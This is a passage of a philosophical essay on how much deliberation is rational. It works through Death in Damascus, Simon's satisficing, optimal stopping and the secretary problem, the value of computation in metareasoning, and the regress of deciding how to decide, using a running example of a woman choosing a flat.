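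Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. In an example he takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath, so the expected value of pressing is 8.9. But he also thinks that 90 per cent of people who would press the button are psychopaths. Once he has decided to press, the expected value of pressing drops to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he regrets his decision before he has carried it out.

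If Johnny instead adjusts gradually, he settles where pressing and not pressing are equally good. At that point he thinks he has a one in eleven chance of being a psychopath and about a 10 per cent chance of pressing, so an equilibrium need not be an even split. (Arntzenius prints −80 for the value after the decision and 10/110 for the chance of pressing, but both seem to be slips. At 10/110, pressing would still be worth slightly more than not pressing.)

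Joyce rejects the ban on foreseeable regret. On the road to Aleppo, the man will be 90 per cent sure that Death is waiting for him there, and he will wish he had stayed. He can foresee this before he leaves, but he can't tell whether he will be right to wish it, since at equilibrium he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Joyce concludes that the regret isn't a decisive reason against going.

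Armendt separates the question of which act is best given the man's beliefs at a particular moment from the question of whether he should act at that moment. Causal decision theory answers the first, but the second requires a further principle, such as Full Information.

### Can he wait for his beliefs to settle?

The cautious man in the table gets closer to 0.5 at every step but never reaches it. If he must be exactly at equilibrium before he acts, he will never finish deliberating. Harper, who co-wrote the original paper on the case, criticises Skyrms's rule for converging slowly in a different problem, a two-player game. One player's best choice is fixed after the first stage, yet after eight stages the rule still leaves her only 99.5 per cent sure of making it. Harper thinks the model needs a rule for taking shortcuts.

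Arntzenius replies that an ideally rational agent doesn't have to adjust step by step, because it is always in equilibrium already. He treats the adjustment as a "crutch" that helps us see that an equilibrium exists. But agents who do have to deliberate their way to equilibrium still face the problem of when to stop.

A better reply for a real agent is that the man can calculate where his deliberation would end up without going through every step. He can set 0.9 − 0.8p equal to 0.1 + 0.8p and get p = 0.5.

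The shortcut works because the problem is so simple. Huttegger (2023) points out in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Joyce's requirement is generally a "tall order" for agents with limited resources, since real deliberation always uses some of those resources. Huttegger sets this aside because he is comparing idealised theories. Joyce's principle covers only freely available evidence, and Skyrms says that a deliberator will feed new information back into his calculations "processing costs permitting". These qualifications are reasonable, but Nora most needs to know how much to deliberate. She loses sleep by deliberating, so she can't settle that with a rule about freely available evidence.

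### Where he starts

Death in Damascus has only one equilibrium, so almost every starting point leads to it. An exception is an agent who uses the rule from evolutionary biology and begins certain that he will go to Aleppo. The rule revises probabilities by multiplying them, so his probability of staying in Damascus remains zero.

Other problems have several equilibria. Suppose the man has a rich friend who predicts his movements as well as Death does and will wait in the predicted city with a gift, worth 2 in Aleppo and 1 in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then worth 2 × (0.1 + 0.8p), and staying is worth 0.9 − 0.8p. Here, leaning towards a city makes it more attractive. The two options are equal when p is about 0.29. If the man starts above that figure, he becomes certain of going to Aleppo and can expect 1.8. If he starts at 0.2, he becomes certain of staying in Damascus and can expect 0.9.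 Two people who know the same facts and deliberate by the same rule may therefore settle on different cities, one much worse than the other, only because their first inclinations differed.

Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats. By this standard, the man would go to Aleppo. However, he would have to find the equilibria and compare them, so reaching one would no longer be enough to end his deliberation. Harper gives a game in which starting with an equal chance for every option seems natural but leads to what he argues is the wrong solution. He concludes that the theory needs some account of which starting points are reasonable. Skyrms's model takes the starting point as given.

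### Choosing when both cities look equal

At p = 0.5 each city is worth 0.5, and the man still has to go to one of them. Joyce says he may go to either, and may "pick" between them, meaning choose by a process that doesn't reflect their merits, such as tossing a coin. Arntzenius is less comfortable with this. He tentatively holds that decision theory evaluates how confident the man should be about what he will do, and doesn't evaluate the acts themselves. He admits that this is odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

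Picking Aleppo gives the man new evidence, which might seem to start the cycle again. Joyce replies that if the man can still change his mind, he hasn't really chosen, and his doubts will take him back to equilibrium. If he can't, the evidence has come too late to use.

The tie is harder to accept. At equilibrium the man gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city, but Death is right 90 per cent of the time, so nine in ten of those who simply pick a city will die. Suppose the man has a coin that Death cannot predict. People who let such a coin decide will survive half the time, yet Joyce calculates that tossing it is worth 0.5, the same as going to either city without it. A causal decision theorist can answer that Death's location is already fixed and tossing the coin won't change it, but most people in the man's position would still toss the coin.

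The LessWrong article *Death in Damascus* reports a similar objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of causal decision theory, put to Joyce. When the man chooses a city, he can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At equilibrium he values the ticket at $5.50, so he would buy it even for $5. But if Death is 90 per cent reliable, such tickets pay only $1.10 on average, and he would usually lose his money.

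The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a version of the case in which Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure where he will go. An agent who deliberates to equilibrium ends up unsure and dies for certain, while one who plunges for either city has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Schwarz suggests that the agent should plunge, though he isn't sure what a theory should say about such cases. If he is right, a rational agent sometimes has to stop deliberating before its beliefs have settled.

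### What would be a respectable amount?

A man who thinks only "Death is here, so I'll go to Aleppo" has stopped too early. He knows about the appointment book, so the obvious next question is what his going to Aleppo would indicate about it. Answering this leads him to conclude that he should stay in Damascus, but asking the same question about staying leads him to choose Aleppo again.

At that point he can reasonably stop. He has the same beliefs, facts and method as he had two steps earlier, so the same reasoning must repeat the cycle, which proves that more of it won't help. Nora's program can never prove this in general, because it can't rule out an argument that it hasn't found yet. A man who adjusts his beliefs gradually never returns to exactly the same ones, but he can prove much the same thing by solving for the equilibrium and seeing that neither city is the better choice there.

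This makes the stopping point unusually precise. Another person could also judge it by checking whether the man had returned to an earlier state without learning anything. How long he deliberated would hardly matter, since repeating the cycle would add nothing.

Recognising the cycle shows only that continuing this line of reasoning won't help. The man may still have a reason to look for a coin to flip, or to ask how Death makes his predictions. Armendt mentions Paul Weirich's version of the problem, in which Death finds anyone who leaves the decision to chance. If the man knows he is in that version, flipping a coin won't help either.

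Suppose the journey also requires a camel, which costs him 0.1. Then going is worth 0.8 − 0.8p, and the two options are equal at p = 0.4375. The equilibrium has shifted slightly towards Damascus, but both acts still look equally good at the equilibrium, so on Joyce's view he may still buy the camel and go. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it indicates as well as what it causes, favours staying, because his chance of survival is one in ten wherever he goes and staying saves him the price of the camel. As with Newcomb's boxes, Pollock's standard does not decide between the theories.

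Most wavering doesn't meet the test for a cycle. Nora's program twice recommended driving, but it had a new reason the second time, so it would have been a mistake to stop just because the recommendation was repeated.

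## Looking for a flat: stopping at "good enough"

The man in Damascus can stop because he sees his reasoning repeat. People who get no such signal often stop because they have found an option that is good enough. Suppose Nora has got the job and needs a flat near it. She could try to find the best one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach, she would list every flat on the market, work out how much she values each for its rent, size, quiet and distance from work, and estimate her chance of getting it. She has no hope of making some of these estimates, such as how likely flat B is to still be free if the landlord of flat A turns her down.

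Herbert Simon proposed a much less demanding procedure in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The agent sets an aspiration level, the lowest value it will accept, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a 1956 paper, which describes an organism with very limited mental abilities that survives this way.

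The level can change during the search. Simon suggests, as a "vague principle", that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Nora might start by wanting a flat worth 85 points out of 100 and lower her level by 5 after every three disappointing viewings. (The scores here and below are invented.) The first three flats score 62, 71 and 78, so she lowers the level to 80. The next three score 55, 74 and 66, so she lowers it to 75. The seventh scores 79 and she takes it. But the third flat, at 78, also meets the new level. If it was still on the market, she could have rung its landlord and skipped the seventh viewing.

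She could also have kept the same level and looked in more places, such as the villages along the railway. Simon thinks that a more persistent organism widens its search more and lowers its level less.

Simon also allows a separate level for each thing the agent cares about. Nora could set one for rent, one for size and one for distance, and take the first flat that meets all three. She would then not have to decide how many square metres are worth ten minutes on the bus.

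### A standard or a shortcut

Simon anticipates the objection that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory would surely prefer $25,000. He replies that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before he hears the next one. He adds that treating all satisfactory prices as equal may be a fair approximation if extra money matters less and less to the seller. Simon's replies support using the level as a way of doing well when one can't compare all the options. Neither implies that a seller with both offers in front of him should be indifferent between them.

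The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common interpretation on which Simon made the stronger claim that satisficing is itself the standard of rational choice. On this reading, someone who takes a good enough flat has done nothing that needs excusing.

Suppose Nora's level is 80 and she is about to sign for a flat worth 82 when an agent offers her one worth 95, which is hers if she wants it. If her level was a shortcut, she should switch, because she was willing to settle for 80 only to save herself more searching. If rationality requires only that she reach her level, she may sign for the flat worth 82 without further reason. That seems wrong, unless she has already given the landlord her word. Unlike an animal that has eaten its fill, which may gain nothing from a second meal, Nora would gain from a better flat.

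Simon's remarks are mixed on whether satisficing is second best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him on people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", which makes it sound second best. In the 1955 paper, however, he separates how an organism should behave given its limits from how it could do better without them, much as Pollock separates real from ideal rationality. Artinger and colleagues report that he later thought "best so far" summed up his idea better than "good enough". On that version, Nora would take the flat worth 95. The most defensible view seems to be that an agent should use a level to decide when to stop looking, then choose the best option it has found.

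### Calculating the level

Nora can calculate the best level if she knows enough about the market. Suppose that flats are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, that there is no end of them, and that each viewing costs her 2 points in fares and lost evenings. If the best flat she has seen scores r, the chance that the next one beats it is (100 − r)/100. When it does, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between r and 100, so it beats r by (100 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the chance of an improvement by its average size gives the expected gain from one more viewing:

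(100 − r)²/200.

She should keep looking while the expected gain from another viewing is more than 2 points, and stop when it is less. At the cut-off the gain is exactly 2, so (100 − r)² = 400 and r = 80. One flat in five scores above 80, so she can expect to view five. If each viewing lost her 8 points instead of 2, (100 − r)² would be 1,600 and the cut-off would fall to 60. Two flats in five would then be good enough, and she could expect to view two and a half on average.

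She only has to think one viewing ahead because her best score so far can never go down. If another viewing isn't worth doing now, it won't be worth doing later.

| Cut-off | Average score of the flat she takes | Expected viewings | Net result at 2 points a viewing | Net result at 8 points a viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (takes the first flat) | 50 | 1 | 48 | 42 |
| 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 75 | 60 |
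| 70 | 85 | 3.3 | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 | 50 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 20 | 57.5 | −62.5 |

Nora should accept a flat exactly when it is worth at least as much as she can expect from continuing to search, so at the best cut-off, the net result equals the cut-off. In an appendix, Simon derived the same rule for the house seller, whose best acceptance price for any day equals the price he can expect if he doesn't sell that day.

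A deadline makes the cut-off fall over time. One version of this is called the Cayley-Moser problem. The lecture slides *Optimal Stopping* present it as a series of take-it-or-leave-it decisions about buying a house, selling an asset or finding a job. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) solves a version in which offers reach a seller at random times before the deadline.

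Suppose Nora has five flats left to see, viewings are free and she can't go back to a flat she has refused. If she reaches the fifth she must take it, and it will be worth 50 on average, so she should accept the fourth only if it scores above 50. Half the time the fourth will beat 50, averaging 75 when it does, and half the time she will end up with the fifth, which averages 50. She can therefore expect 62.5 if she reaches the fourth flat, and this is her cut-off for the third. The same reasoning gives cut-offs of 69.5 for the second and 74.2 for the first. Her cut-off falls with each flat she refuses, although she has learned nothing discouraging about the market.

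### The secretary problem

The calculation is different if Nora can't score flats and can only rank each one against those she has already seen. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can't go back to anyone he has turned down, and wants to hire the best one. Artinger and colleagues explain that he is most likely to succeed if he passes over about the first 37 per cent and then takes the first candidate who is better than all of those.

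The 37 per cent comes from a trade-off. If Nora passes over too few flats, she won't know what a good one looks like, and if she passes over too many, she will probably have let the best one go. Suppose there are many flats and she passes over the first fraction x of them. If the best flat comes later, a fraction t of the way through the list, her chance of getting it is x/t, because she will stop too soon unless the best of the flats before it was among those she passed over. Averaging over all the places where the best flat could be gives a chance of x × ln(1/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is highest when x is 1/e, or about 0.37, and her chance of getting the best flat is then also about 37 per cent. With 20 flats, she should pass over seven, which gives her a 38 per cent chance of getting the best.

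This rule suits someone who counts even the second-best flat as a failure. More than a third of the time, the best flat is among those she passes over, and she has to take whatever comes last. Artinger and colleagues cite work by Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller showing that other goals, such as a high average value, call for a shorter search.

In all these problems, the optimal policy has the form of satisficing. Even in the secretary problem, the best of the early candidates serves as an aspiration level. So if Nora stops at 80, we can't tell from that alone whether she calculated the level or simply likes flats worth 80. But if we know her scores, her costs and the market, we can check whether the level was right and whether she kept to it.

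### Is it any easier to choose the level?

Critics of satisficing object that choosing a good level may be as hard as finding the best option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a buyer whose level is so low that he takes the first car he sees on the lot. His level is clearly wrong, but it is hard to say what the right one is. The calculations above support the objection, since Nora needed to know the spread of scores and the cost of a viewing to arrive at 80. Simon himself says that a seller needs "virtually complete information" about future offers to find the best price. If working out the level takes effort too, Nora also faces the regress of deciding how much effort to put into that.

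Simon answers that a seller without this information can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, without calculating any probabilities. We can test a crude version of this on Nora's market. Suppose she starts at 95, lowers her level by 5 after every viewing and never goes back to an earlier flat. On average, she views 5.3 flats and takes one worth about 87. Subtracting 2 points per viewing leaves her with 76, compared with 80 for the best possible rule. If she uses a fixed level instead, it doesn't have to be exact either, since anything from 70 to 87 brings her within 2 points of the best result.

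If each viewing takes off 8 points, though, the same routine leaves her with only 44, hardly better than the 42 she would get by taking the first flat. So she needs to lower her level at a pace that roughly suits the points lost per viewing, though she doesn't need the exact level.

She can learn that from experience. Artinger and colleagues report that people who get the chance to learn come close to the optimal stopping rule. They also report that used-car dealers, who start with a high price and cut it at intervals, cut it sooner where they have more competitors. Nora is new to the city, but she can ask her colleagues how long they looked. So the objection is weak against people who often make the same kind of choice or can learn from others who do, but much stronger for a choice that someone makes once, in unfamiliar circumstances.

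*Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* examines when the usual properties of the best selling rules still hold if the seller has to learn the spread of offers from the offers themselves. One property that can fail is the cut-off. Suppose Nora knows that either every flat in the city scores 60, or half score 70 and half score 100, and that each viewing deducts 2 points. If the first flat scores 60, she should take it, because all the others are the same. If it scores 70, she should refuse it, because the next one has an even chance of scoring 100. She would then accept a 60 but refuse a 70, which is impossible with a single cut-off.

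### From flats to thoughts

The calculation for when to stop viewing flats assumes that Nora knows the spread of scores, so she usually can't use it to decide when to stop thinking. Artinger and colleagues distinguish risk, where the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where the agent cannot even list the outcomes. They mention Savage's example of planning a picnic, where something may happen that nobody thought of. Thinking usually involves the same kind of uncertainty. On the evening before her interview, Nora could not list what another ten minutes of thought might reveal. She could not have assigned a probability to the timetable's being out of date without first thinking of that possibility.

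The calculation also assumes that viewing one flat doesn't change the value of the others, but a new thought often changes the value of options she has already seen. Suppose she realises that the bakery below a flat she scored at 82 must start work at four in the morning, and lowers the score to 60. If she remembers that her office is moving across the city next year, the score of every flat changes. In the flat search she could look just one viewing ahead because her best score never fell. When she is reasoning it can fall, so an option that reaches her level now may not reach it after the next thought.

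She also can't always tell in advance how long a line of thought will take. A viewing takes an evening and a bus fare, but a line of thought might take a few seconds or keep her awake until three.

These differences rule out copying the formulas, but a looser kind of satisficing can still apply to thinking. Besides the house, Simon's main example in 1955 was chess. He estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon says that studies of expert players show them forming and adjusting their aspirations for a position, so they can stop when they find a good enough move.

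A chess player who finds a forced mate, a line that wins whatever the opponent does, can stop searching with complete confidence, since no other move could achieve more. Most good enough moves are less certain, because the player judges the position to be winning from the replies he has considered, and he may have missed one that proves him wrong.

### A good enough flat and enough reasoning

In the same 1976 paper, Simon calls behaviour substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". An aspiration level tests the option, as does Pollock's requirement that a good enough master plan be better than doing nothing. Pollock's demand for a respectable amount of reasoning tests the deliberation, and an agent can pass either test while failing the other.

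Suppose Nora's level is 80. She sees a photograph of a sunny kitchen and signs the lease that afternoon without reading it or visiting the flat. The flat turns out to be quiet, dry and close to work, and she scores it 85. She has a good enough flat, but she didn't do enough reasoning, because the lease could have contained terms she would have refused.

Now suppose she spends three weeks looking, views fourteen flats, reads the leases and asks the neighbours about noise. No flat scores above 64. Her job starts on Monday and she has nowhere else to stay, so she takes the best of them. She has reasoned enough, since she would not find a better flat by Monday by thinking more, but the flat falls well short of 80.

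A follower of Simon might naturally say that she should have lowered her level as the search went badly, and that by the end a flat worth 64 was good enough. But if the level drops to whatever a careful search turns up, "good enough" means only that she searched carefully, and we would still need a standard for how careful she had to be.

She could try setting a level for the reasoning itself, such as deciding to sign once she has visited the flat in the evening, read the lease and asked about damp. A friend could easily check whether she had done these things. But if the landlord says the bedroom wall gets wet every winter, she has completed the list and still has more to think about.

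## Pricing each further step of thought

Nora's list of checks failed because she wrote it before she heard about the wet wall. A better rule would depend on how much another step of thought could help her at the point she has reached. Under the most precise rival to Pollock's standard, an agent should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the time and other resources the thinking uses. The value of computation is the worth of that expected improvement minus the worth of those resources, so the agent should stop when no further thinking has a positive value.

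The idea of weighing further thought against the effort it takes is about a century old. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, quotes the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a boy picking and eating berries. The boy weighs each handful against the effort of picking it, but barely deliberates. Knight approved, since "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in keeping both low.

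Good later applied this to chess. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 1968 he proposed that a program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much each is likely to improve its move. He later defined "type II rationality", which an agent has if it makes the best choice of how much to think, and about what, before it acts. From the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into rational metareasoning, a method for choosing steps of reasoning by their expected effect on the final choice.

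Suppose Nora has the offer of two flats. (All the figures for her flats are invented.) Flat A is worth 10 to her. Flat B is worth 12 if a single bus goes from there to her office and 4 if she would have to change, and she thinks these equally likely. She has a bus map on her table, so she needs no new information to find out, only some time to trace the routes. If she chooses now, she takes A, because B is worth 8 on average. If she studies the map first, she will take B if it turns out to be worth 12 and A if it doesn't, so she can expect

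½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 11.

Studying the map raises her expected result from 10 to 11, so she should do it if doing so takes less than 1 off that result. If the possible values of B were 4 and 9, the map would be worth nothing to her, because she would take A whatever it showed.

In this calculation, further thinking can never worsen the expected result, before costs are subtracted, because Nora can always go back to the flat she favoured. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes lore among statisticians that a rational person never turns down free information, and that apparent exceptions hide a cost. So if thinking had no cost, the rule would never give Nora a reason to stop.

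### Having an answer ready

An agent can use this rule only if, like OSCAR, it has an answer ready when it stops. An anytime algorithm always has a usable answer and tends to improve it the longer it runs. For example, a route planner might find a route within a second and spend the next few minutes looking for faster ones.

A programmer can run such a planner on many old problems and record the average quality of its answers after each minute. Suppose the average is 60 points after one minute, 75 after two, 83 after three and 87 after four. If using another minute is as bad as losing 5 points of quality, the third minute is worth running because it adds 8 points, but the fourth isn't because it adds only 4, so the planner should stop after three minutes.

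How an agent should arrange its thinking depends on what it knows about its deadline. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, describes a mail-sorting machine that Russell and Devika Subramanian analysed in 1995. The machine has several neural networks for reading handwritten postcodes, and the more accurate ones may take longer. It jams if the next parcel arrives before it has dealt with the last. If the time available is known exactly, the machine should run the most accurate network that will finish in time. If the next parcel might come at any moment, running several faster networks in order of increasing quality can work better, because the machine gets a rough reading early and replaces it with better ones if time allows.

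### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

Nora settled her question in one step with her bus map. Often, though, a single step is useless by itself but valuable as the start of a series.

Suppose flat A is still worth 10, but flat B is now worth 6 + x + y, where x depends on the journey to work and y on the heating bills. Both x and y are equally likely to be +3 or −3, and working out either one takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.1. B is worth 6 on average. Learning x would raise that average to 9 or lower it to 3, but she would still take A in both cases, so learning x alone can't change her choice. Neither can learning y alone.

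However, if x is +3, it is worth going on to y. Half the time y will also be +3, which makes B worth 12, and she will gain 2 by taking it. So she gains 2 in one case out of four, or 0.5 on average. She always takes the first step and takes the second step half the time, which reduces her average gain by 0.15, to 0.35.

| Policy | Expected value of the flat she takes | Expected steps | Net result at 0.1 a step |
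|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Learn x, then choose | 10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Learn x, then y only if x is +3 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 10.35 |
| Learn both x and y | 10.5 | 2 | 10.3 |

A one-step lookahead rule compares only the first two rows, so Nora would follow it by choosing at once. Russell and Wefald used such a rule, which values each step as if it were the last. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the rule is optimal if each computation brings less improvement than the one before, and leads to too little deliberation if this condition fails. The condition fails for Nora because her first step brings no improvement and her second brings an expected improvement of 1.

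Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Whenever it calls for another step, the best policy also continues, because taking one step and then choosing is already better than choosing now. They also show that the best policy stops if the one-step rule calls for stopping now and would still do so whatever the agent went on to learn. Nora's case doesn't meet this condition, because the rule would call for continuing if she learned that x was +3.

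Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which can correct the error by considering any number of further steps, but only about one option at a time. It would solve Nora's problem, since x and y both concern flat B. In a simulated choice among 25 options, it clearly outperformed the other policies they tested, while the one-step policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. However, the blinkered policy takes more computing, and it wouldn't help if Nora had to learn something about both flats before she changed her mind.

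Russell and Wefald show in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the one-step rule's assumption is untenable in general, but the rule can still be useful. A program based on it soundly beat a standard search program at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

The example with x and y also helps explain how Nora could have reasoned enough by Pollock's standard in the tenth minute and not in the eleventh. Suppose each step of thought loses her 0.4. Working out x, and then y if x is +3, would lose her 0.6 on average and gain her only 0.5, so she should take flat A without further thought. Then a neighbour mentions that the journey from flat B is easy, so x is +3. Working out the heating bills would now gain her 1 on average and lose her 0.4. It was right to stop before, but she should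 now think further because of what she has learned. On the evening before her interview, remembering that her wall timetable was a summer one likewise gave her reason to think further.

### How long can the best policy run?

Hay and colleagues show that, under the best policy, deliberation can cost more than the decision is worth in a particular case, but not on average. The expected number of steps is at most the value of perfect information (what it would be worth to know everything relevant at once) divided by the cost of a step. For Nora's flats at 0.1 a step, this limit is 0.5/0.1 = 5 steps, and she can expect to take 1.5.

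In a particular case, however, the best policy may keep deliberating for any length of time. Hay and colleagues describe a program choosing between two moves in a game. The first move wins half the time. The second wins either one third or two thirds of the time, and the program initially treats these rates as equally likely. It can simulate the rest of the game after the second move any number of times, but each simulation lowers its payoff by, say, 0.005 of a win.

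At this cost, the program should keep simulating until wins outnumber losses by two, then play the second move, or until losses outnumber wins by two, then play the first. This takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever wins and losses are level, the program is back where it began, with a four in nine chance of being level again two simulations later. (Hay and colleagues print one in three, which seems to be a slip.) About one time in 650, it will need at least 18 simulations, at a total cost of at least 0.09. That is more than the 0.083 it would have been worth, at the start, to know for certain how often the second move wins.

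The program isn't making a mistake when this happens, because it can't recover what it has already spent and its prospects are as good as they were at the start. The man in Damascus could stop when he returned to an earlier state because his reasoning was bound to repeat. Returning to the start doesn't give the program the same reason to stop, since its next simulation may come out differently.

Another result of Hay and colleagues shows that, at the same cost, the program would never need more than 47 simulations if it initially treated every winning rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the second move. The costs and method are unchanged, so the program's initial belief about the second move determines whether there is an upper limit on how many simulations it should run.

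The value of a line of thought also depends on the other options available. In another of their examples, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances, and investigating either subtracts 0.2 from the result. A third option has a known value. If the third is worth 0, one can work out that it is best to investigate the first option first, with an expected result of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, starting with the second is better, by 1.20 to 1.14. So Nora can't give each of her questions a fixed value and work through them in that order, because the right order may change when she thinks of another flat.

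### Deciding how to decide

Nora had to compare four policies to find the one worth 10.35. If the effort outweighed the 0.35 she gained, she would have done better to take flat A at once. She could try to work out in advance whether the comparison was worth making, but this would start the regress of higher-order decisions.

Weatherson sets out the regress in the economist John Conlisk's notation. Let P be the original problem, treated as though thinking used no resources. Let F(P) be the problem of doing as well as possible at P when thinking does use resources. Solving F(P) also uses resources, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on. Conlisk suggested that after a few rounds the problems become so convoluted that one may safely ignore them. Weatherson finds this unsatisfying because a problem that is convoluted to state can still have serious consequences. Also, F(F(P)) may be harder than P,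 so the theorist has no evident reason to stop there.

Morton, in *Knowing What to Think About*, says that an intelligent human being would very rarely gain by reflecting on the principles that should govern her reflections. That is surely right, but a theory that requires her to consider the time and effort of thinking still has to avoid sending her into the regress. The regress depends on the assumption that an agent can do the rational thing about a problem only by solving it. The replies deny this in different ways.

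One reply is to adopt a fixed rule that takes little effort to apply, and to follow it without reassessing it each time. Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains, but a program can often do better with a little metareasoning than with none. A person can also work out a rule once and use it many times. Weatherson reports a suggestion by the economist Miles Kimball that someone might spend one afternoon deciding how carefully to compare prices on all her future shopping trips. If Nora loses 2 units of value by working out a rule and gains 0.35 each time she uses it, her total gain exceeds the loss by the sixth use. Such a rule helps much less with a choice she will make only once.

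She might also learn the rule from past cases. Hay and colleagues did this for a program that plays Go on a small board. The program stopped simulating and moved when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and it could then use the saved simulations on later moves. They found a good threshold by playing many games with different ones, without having to calculate the true value of a simulation. With the best threshold, the program won 64 per cent of its games against a standard rival when each had a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations a move.

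The Go program played thousands of games and got the result of each. People often lack this kind of feedback. If Nora stops too early and takes a dull flat, she may never find out what she would have learned from another evening of thought. She is more likely to notice the evenings she wasted, so with experience she could come to think too little.

The most ambitious reply separates the standard for judging an agent from the instructions the agent follows. Weatherson holds that a rational thinker follows the best procedure for F(P) but doesn't have to work out that it is the best or follow it for that reason. She only needs dispositions that lead her to act in line with the correct solution. The regress never starts on this view because she has no higher-order problem to solve. Weatherson also says, much as Pollock does about written rules, that any theory of rationality has to allow some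 rules that people simply follow.

Icard makes the same separation with a formula. He assesses a program π, meaning any procedure that turns what an agent perceives into action, by

V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

where U(π) measures how well the agent does at its task by following the program and C(π) is the cost of running it. A program is resource rational to the extent that V(π) is high. The agent need not know the formula or try to maximise anything. If thinking about a question would cost more than it gained, the best program doesn't think about it at all. Icard points out that someone who deliberates about whether to deliberate has, by then, already passed up every program that starts by acting.

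This reply stops the regress. But Icard acknowledges research suggesting that the best program for a task may be as hard to find as the answer to the task itself, and that evolution may be no better placed to find it. In complicated settings even the theorist can't say what the best program is, so a critic who wants to know whether Nora thought long enough would have a clear definition but no way to apply it.

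A critic also has to choose which cases to assess a program on. Suppose that driving is the right choice for Nora's interview. If her critic looks only at that Tuesday, the best program for her was "drive, without thinking", since it gave the right answer and took no time. To avoid this result, he has to assess programs over a range of journeys Nora might have faced, including some on which the train is better. Whether she should have thought for five minutes or fifty may then depend on which journeys he includes.

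### Chickpeas and eggs

Weatherson uses everyday shopping to argue that an action can be rational without maximising expected utility. A man called David wants a tin of chickpeas and finds a shelf full of them. He can rationally take any tin that is easy to reach and not obviously damaged. But if he had to maximise expected utility, he could choose freely only among tins that were exactly equal, and they never are. One is slightly nearer, another has a small tear in its label, and a third looks a little faded, which makes it very slightly more likely to be old. These differences might matter one time in a million, but that is enough to break a tie, so only one tin would be permissible. Looking for that tin would also leave David worse off, because the effort of searching would outweigh anything he could gain by finding it.

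A defender of expected utility can reply that David is choosing between procedures, and that grabbing the nearest tin has a higher expected utility than inspecting them all once his time is included. Weatherson largely agrees, since on his view the best procedure is the one that does best when thinking uses up resources. His argument is an objection to applying the theory to the individual tins, but it does not rule out applying it to ways of choosing.

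This may not remove the original difficulty. Always taking the nearest tin and always taking the one to its left are also procedures, and their expected utilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. If only the best procedure is rational, David again has just one permissible tin. Weatherson could say that a procedure close to the best is good enough, but he would then need to say how close it must be.

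David's other purchases show how the effort of checking affects whether it is worthwhile. He also buys milk and eggs, which cost the same as the chickpeas. He reads the date on the milk, which is in large print, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks, but he makes no such check on the chickpeas. Weatherson explains that David should use a simple model of the shop in which any undamaged tin is safe, because he could do almost nothing about the tiny risk that it isn't. He shouldn't make the same assumption about the eggs, since looking at them takes a second. If one carton in twenty had a crack that David would pay a dollar to avoid, opening the lid would save him about five cents on average.

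Higher stakes raise the respectable amount of thought only if further thought has some chance of changing the choice. The man in Damascus has his life at stake, but he would gain nothing from another round of the same reasoning. Even small stakes can justify a check that is quick and often finds something.

Weatherson also defends taking into account the time and effort that thinking takes. Theorists already accept that an agent with limited information should maximise expected utility, and they don't blame her for missing the option that would have turned out best. He borrows from Conlisk the idea of Martian economists, who treat limits on computing the way human economists treat limits on information. Suppose someone will win a reward for saying correctly whether a complicated formula is a logical truth, and can pay a small fee for a computer that will settle it. The ideal act is to give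 the right answer without paying the fee. A Martian would point out that anyone who answered without the computer would be relying on luck, just as human economists say of someone who bets everything on the horse that happens to win. If we excuse people for not knowing the future, it seems arbitrary not to excuse them for failing to work out a long proof.

### Where the price and the probabilities come from

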